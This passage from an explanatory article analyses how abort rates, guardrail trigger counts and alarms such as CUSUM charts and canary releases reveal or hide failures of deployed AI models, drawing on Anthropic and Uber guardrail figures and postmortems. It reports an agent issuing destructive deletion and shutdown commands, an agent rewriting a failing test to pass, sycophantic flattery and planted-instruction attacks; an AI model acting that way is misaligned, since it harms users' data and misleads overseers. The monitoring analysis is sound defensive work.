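The abort rate falls whenever users are less likely to abort a sycophantic turn than an ordinary one, however common the flattery is, and more flattery lowers it further. In this example, about 2.1% of users in the affected turns would have to notice the flattery and press stop to keep the rate at 6%. An operator who treats a falling abort rate as an improvement would keep the update and might look for more like it. Such a change can reach the public, as OpenAI's [GPT-4o update of April 2025](#) did before the company withdrew it after complaints about flattery.

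Adding a second satisfaction signal does not solve this. After such an update, aborts would probably fall, thumbs ratings would rise, and more users would say they planned to come back. An operator might take their agreement as confirmation, but all these signals depend on the same user's opinion of the same answer. Someone other than the user has to judge the answers to find failures that users like, for instance by [reviewing random conversations](#).

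## What a guardrail trigger count measures

A guardrail checks text whether or not the user notices or minds a failure, so trigger counts can include some failures that abort rates miss. But a guardrail detects only what its designers built it to detect. A filter for account numbers won't fire on an invented court ruling, and many of the best-documented guardrails target misuse by users, such as requests for help with weapons, rather than mistakes by the model.

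### From a request to a log entry

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a plant toxin is dangerous, because a child may have eaten some berries. The guardrail's classifier scores either the latest message or the whole conversation. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system takes some action and writes a log entry.

Operators sometimes set the threshold so low that most triggers come from harmless requests. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The filter had a wide "safety margin", meaning that it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless, because helping someone build a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The nurse's question could easily fall within this margin, in which case the trigger would be a false positive even though the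 filter was working as intended.

A guardrail may block a request, reroute it to another model, or only add a warning. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes a similar fallback for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that scans files and web pages for planted instructions and only adds a warning for the agent. Two operators with identical traffic could therefore report very different counts if one includes warnings and reroutes and the other includes only blocks. Users may not know that a guardrail has triggered. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised for the design of one Fable 5 safeguard, which restricts work on developing advanced language models, and decided to make it visible to users.

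The count also depends on which part of the guardrail writes the log entry. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic, in which a first filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. Per million requests, this is about 55,000 escalations and 500 final triggers.

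### Input, output and action triggers

An input trigger fires on what a user asks, as with the nurse's question. The guardrail checks the input before the model writes anything, so the trigger is not evidence of a model failure. If input triggers double after a news story about poisonous berries, people are asking about different things, and the model may be working as well as before. For agents, the input also includes web pages and files, so a trigger may reflect what a third party wrote.

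An output trigger fires on something the model produced. If a bank's chatbot drafts an answer containing another customer's account number and the filter stops it, the model has failed and the guardrail has contained the failure. A correct output trigger is therefore evidence of a model failure. Some newer filters, including the second stage of Anthropic's system, check the question and the answer together. Operators of these filters need to record whether the filter fired before or after the model began to respond.

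An action trigger fires on what an agent tries to do, and a correct one is the most direct evidence of failure among the three. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and Claude issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The guardrail flagged the commands before they ran.

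But most of an agent's actions never reach this guardrail. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user approves actions, lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check. An agent that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program would not trigger the guardrail, even though it has failed at its task. The rate of action triggers should therefore be calculated per action checked.

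### A formula for the trigger count

Let N be the number of requests that a guardrail checks, π the share that is harmful, r the guardrail's recall and q its false positive rate. The expected number of triggers T is then

T = N[π·r + (1 − π)·q]

The first term counts harmful requests the guardrail catches, and the second counts harmless ones it flags by mistake. The same formula works for output and action triggers if N is the number of answers or actions checked.

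Suppose a guardrail checks a million requests a day, of which 0.01%, or 100, are harmful. It catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The guardrail then produces 90 correct triggers and about 1,000 false ones, or about 1,090 in total, so its precision is about 8%. The table shows the effect of changing some of these quantities while the others stay the same.

| Change | Triggers | Correct triggers | Precision | Harmful requests missed |
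|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 90 | 8% | 10 |
| Twice as many harmful requests | 1,180 | 180 | 15% | 20 |
| False positive rate doubles to 0.2% | 2,090 | 90 | 4% | 10 |
| Recall halves to 0.45 | 1,045 | 45 | 4% | 55 |
| Twice as many harmful requests and recall halves | 1,090 | 90 | 8% | 110 |

The count rises most when the false positive rate doubles, which makes the guardrail more annoying but lets no more harmful requests through. Halving recall is far more dangerous, because 55 harmful requests get through instead of 10, yet the count falls by only 4%. An operator might overlook such a small drop or take it as good news.

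In the last row, the count doesn't change, although the guardrail misses eleven times as many harmful requests. The operator knows N and T but not π, r or q, and many combinations of these three produce the same total. More traffic doesn't help, because a larger N multiplies both terms equally.

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, draw the same distinction for the filters that protect Uber's customer-facing agents. They use block rates to find examples worth investigating, but state that these rates are not estimates of false positive or false negative rates. Estimating those requires cases with known answers or an independently judged sample. Reviewing the triggers alone can establish precision but not recall, because the missed cases are among the requests that triggered nothing. One way to measure recall is to send [planted test cases](#) through the live system.

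### Retries, new customers and new filters

The formula treats requests as separate events, but triggers often come in clusters. If a filter flags a biologist's harmless request and the biologist's software automatically resends it 300 times, the filter will probably flag it every time. The day's count then rises 28%, from 1,090 to 1,390, because of one mistake. A single agent can also trigger a guardrail repeatedly. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent tries another route, and the system hands control back to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. One agent can therefore produce as many triggers as 20 agents that are each blocked once.

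A new group of customers can have an even larger effect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's earlier filters, reports that they flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Suppose a chemistry company signs up and accounts for 10,000 of the million daily requests in the example. The total rises to about 1,230 triggers if its questions resemble the MMLU ones and to about 3,685 if they resemble the GPQA ones, even though the filter is the same and the company is asking nothing harmful.

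Fable 5's guardrails also triggered at different rates on different traffic. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks its guardrails diverted to an older model, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, the guardrails diverted about 15% of them.

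A change in the languages people use may lower the trigger count even as the filter misses more harmful requests. A filter trained mostly on English examples may well have lower recall in other languages. If 30 of the 100 harmful requests are in a language where recall is only 0.3, the filter catches 9 of those and 63 of the other 70. The trigger count falls from 1,090 to about 1,072, while the number of missed requests rises from 10 to 28.

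A new version of a filter can raise or lower the count. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity filter at the end of June that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, a retrained biology filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If a dashboard had shown these fallbacks dropping from 1,000 a day to 150 after the August update, an operator who didn't know about the new filter might have concluded that misuse had fallen sharply.

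A developer can also release a new filter and a new model at the same time, which makes their effects as hard to separate as those of Codex's new model and new Enter key. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a single September update included both new models and less restrictive filters, and that some users had roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

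A model update alone can change the filter. The first stage of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal numbers a model computes while it writes. These numbers differ between models, so an operator who replaces the model must also replace or recalibrate the probe.

### When the model refuses first

Models also refuse many harmful requests on their own, so an output filter's trigger count depends partly on how often the model refuses. Suppose the model in the example declines 70 of the 100 harmful requests. The output filter then receives 30 harmful answers and catches 27 of them, and it also flags about 1,000 harmless answers. If an update weakens the model so that it declines only 20 requests, the filter receives 80 harmful answers and catches 72. Triggers rise from about 1,027 to about 1,072, while harmful answers that reach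 users rise from three to eight. An input filter on the same traffic would show no change, because it checks requests before the model responds.

Trigger counts are also hard to compare between systems because the model and the filter can both stop the same attack. In tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic found that Claude alone refused 14% of attack attempts, and that 4.4% succeeded with the filters on. At those rates, Claude and the filters together would stop 956 of 1,000 attempts. The log could contain anywhere from 816 triggers, if the filters never fire on the 140 attempts Claude would refuse anyway, to 956, if they always do.

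Refusals can distort error rates as well as counts. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for genetic designs, tested language models on 200 sequences, 100 toxin stand-ins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Its recall and false positive rate therefore describe only the remaining 111 sequences, of which 26% were toxin stand-ins, compared with 50% of the full set. If the sequences it refused were the hardest to judge, the published rates would make it look more accurate than it is.

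Some rejections are purely technical. Uber's system rejects the 2.1% of production prompts that exceed its length limit before they reach the classifier, and tracks these rejections separately. In a million requests, there would be 21,000 of them, so including them in the trigger count would far outnumber the 1,090 triggers in the example.

### Published error rates

The figures companies have published for guardrails in use don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic reported a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on live traffic with its first Constitutional Classifiers, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor to those classifiers on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on its decisions. It flagged 0.05% of requests.

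Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries and describes it as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which is T/N in the formula and includes any correct triggers. The false positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, and the figure alone gives no information about recall. If 0.01% of requests were harmful and the filter caught 90% of them, 90 of the 500 triggers per million requests would be correct and the false positive rate would be about 0.04%.

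The 87% drop also compares two different measures, an increase in refusals and a share of requests flagged. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, a version of the older design flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's 0.050% is a drop of about a third.

The same comparison shows that fewer triggers do not necessarily mean weaker protection. Hired testers who tried to defeat the older design found about 0.019 serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts. An intermediate design flagged 0.038% of traffic, about half as much as the older design, but the testers found weaknesses in it less than half as often. The final system flagged more traffic than the intermediate one and had the lowest rate of weaknesses, 0.005 per 1,000 attempts. The ranking is uncertain because the final system's rate is based on a single discovery, but the trigger rates clearly could not have predicted that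 ranking.

Anthropic published separate estimates of how often the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode flags harmless actions and how often it misses dangerous ones. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

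The 17% is the most relevant of these figures because it comes from real mistakes by the agent, but it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and the classifier may do worse on those.

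Later tests produced other values for recall. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%), while paid human testers caught 143 (13.6%). On artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Recall depends on the test cases as much as on the classifier, so an operator can use these figures in the formula only after checking that the cases resemble its own traffic.

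Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions in production and allows less than 2% of the interactions it should stop. They don't give sample sizes. The guardrail can also block off-topic requests, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice, so many of its correct triggers may be unrelated to safety.

In benchmark tests by Pal and colleagues, the guardrail's false positive rate depended heavily on how they labelled mixed requests, which combine a legitimate task with something the agent shouldn't do. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of these. For the same set of guardrail decisions, the false positive rate was 3.6% when they counted these blocks as correct and 17.1% when they counted them as mistakes.

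Rates per session and rates per request are also easy to confuse. If a typical session contained 20 requests and triggers were independent, a guardrail that fired in 5% of sessions would fire on about 0.26% of requests. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for its earlier filter.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses Claude Code, found at least one auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. It presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial, so the figure could arise without any dangerous actions. Gusto's staff would have to read a sample of the denials to estimate how many were correct.

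### Making the count easier to interpret

The simplest improvement is to log the filter's version and threshold with every decision. Uber's system records the policy version, the agent, whether it checked a request or a response, and the outcome. To change a policy, its engineers always edit a copy rather than the one in use and give the copy a new version number, so each number always refers to the same rules.

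It also helps to store the score of every request, including those that didn't trigger the guardrail. If an operator raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, they can continue the old series by counting the stored scores above 0.8. This works only while the classifier stays the same, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different in another version.

When the classifier changes, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side on the same traffic, with only one of them allowed to block. Suppose an old filter with a recall of 0.9 flags 1,090 requests and a new one with a recall of 0.45 flags 1,045. The totals are similar, but the filters may disagree about many requests. If 845 requests trigger both, 245 trigger only the old filter and 200 only the new one. Reviewers who read these 445 disagreements might find 45 harmful requests, all caught by the old filter and missed by the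 new one, which would give them good reason to reject the update.

Pal and colleagues use this method before any new policy goes live. They treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate rather than proof that the new policy is wrong, since the old filter may be wrong instead. To label live traffic, a stronger model judges each interaction without knowing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because a harmful request that both the model and the guardrail miss produces no disagreement.

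To account for retries, operators can report the number of distinct accounts alongside the number of triggers. The biologist's 300 repeated requests would then add 300 to the trigger count and at most one to the account count. Neither count should replace the other, because a single account that makes 300 genuine attempts to get help with a weapon deserves urgent attention, and one person can open many accounts. Counting distinct accounts is therefore only a partial defence against people who [flood a filter deliberately](#).

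Finally, operators should report input, output and action triggers separately. Suppose the 1,090 daily triggers consist of 900 on inputs, 150 on outputs and 40 on actions, and an update makes the agent twice as likely to attempt something dangerous. If action triggers double to 80, the total rises by less than 4%, which [ordinary day-to-day variation](#) could easily hide. A separate chart of action triggers, the type that bears most directly on the agent's behaviour, would show the doubling, and reviewers would have only 80 entries to read.

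## When a rise in a count is evidence of an incident

Charting user groups and trigger types separately makes a change easier to see, but the operator must still decide how large a rise should be before someone reads the sessions. The simplest alarm goes off when a day's figure exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 6.5% for a chatbot whose abort rate normally averages 6%.

*Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, evaluates alarms by four properties: precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Precision and recall here apply to alarms instead of single guardrail triggers. Detection time is how long the alarm takes to go off after the trouble starts, and reset time is how long it continues after the trouble ends.

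Improving one property of an alarm tends to worsen another. Google's example is a service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. An alarm based on the error rate of the last ten minutes goes off 0.6 seconds into a total outage, but it could also go off 144 times a day while the service still meets its target. Averaging over 36 hours removes most of these needless alarms, but after a total outage the alarm continues for another 36 hours because the outage stays in the average. Google's recommended alarm goes off only if the error rate is too high over both a long window and one about a twelfth as long. The long window filters out brief disturbances, and the short one ends the alarm soon after the service recovers.

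This advice applies only partly to aborts. Each error in Google's example is a failure, so Google can allow 0.1% of requests to fail and measure how fast a service uses up that allowance. An abort may have nothing to do with a failure, so an operator can only check whether the abort rate is unusual, which depends on how much the rate varies when nothing is wrong.

### Random variation and daily swings

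Even if every turn had a 6% chance of an abort, the abort rate would vary slightly from day to day. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a rate p and n turns, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.075 percentage points for a 6% rate and 100,000 turns a day. The new failure in the earlier example, which occurred in 1% of turns, added 0.19 points to the abort rate, or 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large on fewer than 1% of days.

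With 2,000 turns a day, the standard error is 0.53 points, nearly three times the size of the rise. The operator would need 50 days of traffic for the rise to reach the same 2.5 standard errors.

The formula also assumes that turns are independent, but one impatient user may abort ten in a row. Suppose each user takes ten turns a day and the correlation between any two of a user's turns is 0.1. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1.4, so the 0.19-point rise is only 1.8 standard errors.

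Ordinary daily swings in the abort rate are often a bigger problem than sampling error. Servers slow down, a large customer starts a new project, and people do different work on Fridays. If these changes typically move the rate by half a percentage point, they will hide a 0.19-point rise. More traffic reduces the standard error but not the swings.

Some swings are regular, so the operator can correct for them, for instance by comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays. Otherwise, normal variation can trigger alerts. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examines nine days of alerts from more than 200 cloud systems at a large internet company. Some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. Many thresholds were so low that normal fluctuations crossed them, and on one machine, scheduled restarts caused a surge of alerts every night.

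The chance variation in a trigger count is roughly the square root of the count. In the earlier example, an update doubled an agent's action triggers from 40 to 80 a day. A count of 40 typically varies by about 6, so this rise is more than six times the chance variation. The total of 1,090 typically varies by about 33, so the same 40 extra triggers are only 1.2 times its chance variation. In practice, both counts will vary more than this, because retries produce triggers in clusters.

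Large failures are much easier to detect. If an update broke 10% of turns and users reacted as before, the abort rate would rise by 1.9 points. At about 4,200 turns an hour, that rise would be five standard errors within the first hour, and well above half-point swings.

### How many alarms are real

When incidents are rare, most alarms can be false even if an alarm seldom goes off on ordinary days. Suppose incidents occur on 1 day in 100, and an alarm goes off on 80% of incident days and 5% of ordinary days. In 1,000 days, there would be 8 alarms on the 10 incident days and about 50 on the 990 ordinary days, so only about 1 alarm in 7 would be real. Over a year, the operator would investigate about 21 alarms and find about 3 incidents.

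An alarm therefore raises the probability of an incident from 1% to 14%. That is enough to justify reading some sessions, but not announcing that the model has failed. A day without an alarm lowers the probability to 0.2%, though only for the kinds of incident that affect the count.

In the chatbot example, a threshold of 6.12% would give these error rates if chance is the only source of variation and each incident adds 0.19 percentage points for one day. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

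| Threshold | Ordinary days with an alarm | Incident days caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.12% | 5% | 80% | 14% |
| 6.15% | 2.3% | 69% | 24% |
| 6.23% | 0.1% | 31% | 70% |

With the highest threshold, most alarms are real, but the operator misses more than two-thirds of the incidents. If the rate also swings by half a percentage point from day to day, the operator has to raise the threshold to 6.83% to keep false alarms to 5% of ordinary days. The alarm then catches 10% of incidents, and about 1 alarm in 50 is real.

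Splitting the counts creates more opportunities for false alarms. If an operator watches 20 independent charts and each gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days, the operator will see at least one false alarm on 64% of ordinary days. The thresholds for separate charts must therefore be stricter than the threshold for a single total.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if the software flagged all 20, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it instead raised 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, at most about 2% would be real, and Axelsson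 expected that everyone would stop caring when the alarm went off.

His figures were assumptions, but later measurements point to the same conclusion. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) studied the alerts at a working security centre. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) reports that the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and that 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason, so the detection rules often worked as written when nothing was wrong.

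### Alert fatigue

People start to ignore an alarm that is repeatedly false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how security analysts with too many alerts suppress whole categories, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign, which leaves gaps for skilled attackers. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated.

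Hospitals have the same problem. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care call for any action. In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. An AI operator whose alarms are real 1 time in 7 has lower precision than these wards, but its 21 alarms a year are far easier to handle than a constant stream. Staff who expect false alarms may also [dismiss a real report](#).

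Operators often respond to a false alarm by adding an exception for whatever caused it. For example, if one customer's impatient staff keep setting off the abort alarm, the operator might leave that customer out of the count. Each exception may be reasonable, but they accumulate. Dhananjeyan and U examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. The study didn't cover how individual companies modify the shared rules, but their private exceptions are likely to need expiry dates too.

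Analysts can also rank alerts instead of silencing them, starting with the most suspicious and working down until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight sets of security alerts. They scored each alert by its severity and by patterns such as several rules firing on the same machine within a short time. On average, a real alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for a random order. Four of the five environments that supplied the data were test networks, so the method may work less well in ordinary companies.

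An AI operator could apply the same idea by prioritizing cases where different signals rise together. If a second alarm with the same error rates goes off on the same day, and the two are independent, the probability of an incident rises from 14% to 72%. But the signals may not be independent. A wave of new customers, for example, could raise both aborts and guardrail triggers without any failure, and the second alarm would then add little evidence.

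### Adding up small rises over several days

A failure that lasts for weeks may never push the abort rate over a daily threshold, but it will keep the rate slightly above normal. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up these small excesses. Each day, the operator calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the day's rate exceeds the baseline, and updates a running total C:

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + z − k)

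The alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k lowers C on ordinary days, so chance variation rarely builds up. Because C cannot fall below zero, a run of good weeks does not offset a later failure. Bourazas's university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), give the best value of k as half the rise the operator wants to detect.

Suppose the baseline is 6%, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, k is 0.5 and h is 5. If the abort rate is 6.6%, 6.4% and 5.9% on three successive days, z is 1.2, 0.8 and −0.2, and C goes from 0 to 0.7, 1.0 and 0.3. If the rate then stays at 6.6%, C grows by 0.7 a day and passes h on the seventh day. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the baseline, or 7.5%, would not have gone off on any of these days.

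The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this kind of CUSUM with a threshold of three standard deviations applied to each observation. With one observation a day, the average number of days before an alarm is:

| Lasting change in the rate | Single-day threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
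| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is much faster for small rises and slightly slower for large ones, so it makes sense to run both.

A CUSUM is still slow to detect the failure in the chatbot example. With half-point swings, a 0.19-point rise is only about 0.37 standard deviations. If the operator accepts one false alarm every 200 days on average, a formula in Bourazas's slides estimates that a CUSUM with k = 0.25 would take about 28 days to detect the rise, compared with about 73 days for a single-day threshold. At 1,000 failures a day, about 28,000 would occur before anyone investigated, even with the CUSUM.

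These figures hold only if one day's rate doesn't help predict the next. If it does, false alarms become much more frequent. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations cuts the average gap between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Abort rates probably are correlated in this way, because a busy project or a slow server can affect them for several days. The usual remedy is to predict each day's rate from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors instead.

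A CUSUM also estimates the start of the change as the day after C was last at zero. The operator can look up that date in the release log. If the rise started the day after a model update, the update is the obvious candidate for the cause, though an interface change or a new customer arriving at the same time could also explain it.

If the baseline is a rolling average of the last four weeks, it gradually absorbs a lasting failure, and after a month the higher rate looks normal. A fixed baseline avoids this but eventually produces alarms for harmless changes. In the earlier example, the abort rate rose from 5.8% to 7.0% only because users gained experience. A CUSUM would detect this rise more reliably than a daily threshold, but the alarm would be false.

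### Running two versions at the same time

A stronger remedy is to run the old and new versions side by side and assign users to them at random. A wave of new customers, a slow server or a public holiday then affects both groups about equally, so it doesn't distort the difference between their abort rates. Software companies often do this on a small scale before a full release, which they call canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to give the change to a subset of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses the result. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the navigation app's incidents. That estimate is for conventional software, where many failures show up directly as errors.

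If the chatbot's 100,000 daily turns are split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 50,000), or 0.15 points. The 0.19-point effect is 1.3 standard errors after one day and 3.3 after a week. The standard error is twice as large as it would be for a single series with all the traffic, because each group has half the turns and both rates are uncertain. The operator accepts this extra chance variation to cancel the half-point swings that would otherwise delay detection for weeks.

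An even split of traffic exposes many people to a faulty version. In a week, the new version would handle 350,000 turns and produce 3,500 of the new failures. If the operator gives it only 5% of traffic, the test takes about 37 days to reach the same 3.3 standard errors, but only about 1,850 failures occur. A company that releases a new model every few weeks may not be able to wait that long.

The assignment has to be random, because if users can volunteer for the new version, more of the volunteers may be experienced users, who interrupt more often anyway. The operator should also assign whole users rather than single turns, since a bad answer can affect how someone reacts to the next one, and calculate a standard error that accounts for several turns coming from the same person. The operator should decide in advance how long the test will last. An operator who checks every day for a week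 and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level has roughly a 1 in 6 chance of a false alarm.

When the difference is clear, random assignment shows that the new version caused the extra aborts, but it may have done so by being slower rather than by failing more often. If users have a 2% chance of pressing stop in any given minute, lengthening every turn from 60 to 66 seconds raises the abort rate by about 0.2 points, as much as the new failure does. Someone still has to read aborted sessions from both groups to find out why users pressed stop.

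### Failures that the comparison misses

A comparison can't detect a failure that both versions share. If the old and new versions each invent a court ruling in 1% of answers, the difference is zero. ACM Queue (2018) says that Google's canary analysis service tests whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old one and doesn't try to establish whether either is healthy. A fault in a component that both versions use, such as a search tool, would also affect both equally. A new version that flatters its users could pass with a lower abort rate than the old one.

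Failures in small groups are also easy to miss. Suppose the new version fails in 20% of turns in one language, which accounts for 0.5% of traffic. This raises the overall abort rate by only about 0.02 points, and with traffic split evenly between the two versions, the difference would take almost two years to reach 3.3 standard errors. Within that language, the abort rate rises by about 3.8 points, which is more than four standard errors after a week, even with only 250 turns a day for each version. The operator could find the failure quickly by charting that language separately, but would have to think of the right group first. A failure that affects only users with a rare combination of software and settings may not match any label in the log.

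Operators need to investigate every rare but severe failure without waiting for a rate to rise. If a new agent destroys a customer's data about once in 350,000 turns, a week-long test of 350,000 turns has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and a single case would have no visible effect on the average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. It treats any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint. Investigation only begins after the harm, so operators also need safeguards that prevent it, such as permission limits, backups and approval before an agent deletes anything.

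## How recent AI failures were detected

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when Claude or its coding agent got worse for some users and the company took weeks to find the causes. User complaints led to the discovery in both cases. User aborts and guardrail triggers appear in neither account, but an outside analysis of the second period includes counts of both.

### Claude, August and September 2025

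Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude. One began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs and received worse answers. At first, this bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

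The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. The second bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally made Claude produce text that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The third affected how Claude chooses each token (a word or part of a word), which it does by calculating a probability for every possible token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Several chips share this work, and because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision, the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. When they rewrote the code to fix the problem and removed the workaround, they exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut gave wrong results only under certain conditions, so the same prompt could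 work once and fail the next time.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints persisted and became more frequent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load balancing change, but staff didn't immediately connect the increase to the change.

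Anthropic's usual checks before and during a release, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small canary releases, did not reveal the decline. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes, which means it can still pass a test after a bad step. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory.

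Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. The same controls would limit their access to aborted sessions after an abort alarm.

Anthropic rolled back the misconfiguration after 8 days and deployed a fix for the misrouting after 30 days. It removed the faulty token selection from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the bug.

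The abort formula gives a rough estimate of how much an abort-rate alarm could have helped. Suppose the normal abort rate was 6%, every misrouted request produced a failure, and 20% of those failures led to an abort (n·s = 0.2). The bug would then have raised the abort rate by 0.15 percentage points in early August. That is smaller than the 0.19-point rise that a CUSUM took about 28 days to detect amid ordinary daily swings. In the worst hour, the rate would have risen by 3 points, which an operator with Anthropic's traffic could hardly have missed. These assumptions probably overstate the rise, since some misrouted answers were probably good enough and programs that call Claude have no stop button.

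Charting the abort rate separately for each type of server could have worked much better. Under the same assumptions, users would have aborted about 25% of misrouted requests from the first day, however small a share of total traffic those requests were. The same users would also have received repeated bad answers, because after one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one misrouted message.

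### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The second set of failures came from changes to the coding product, while the underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three decisions.

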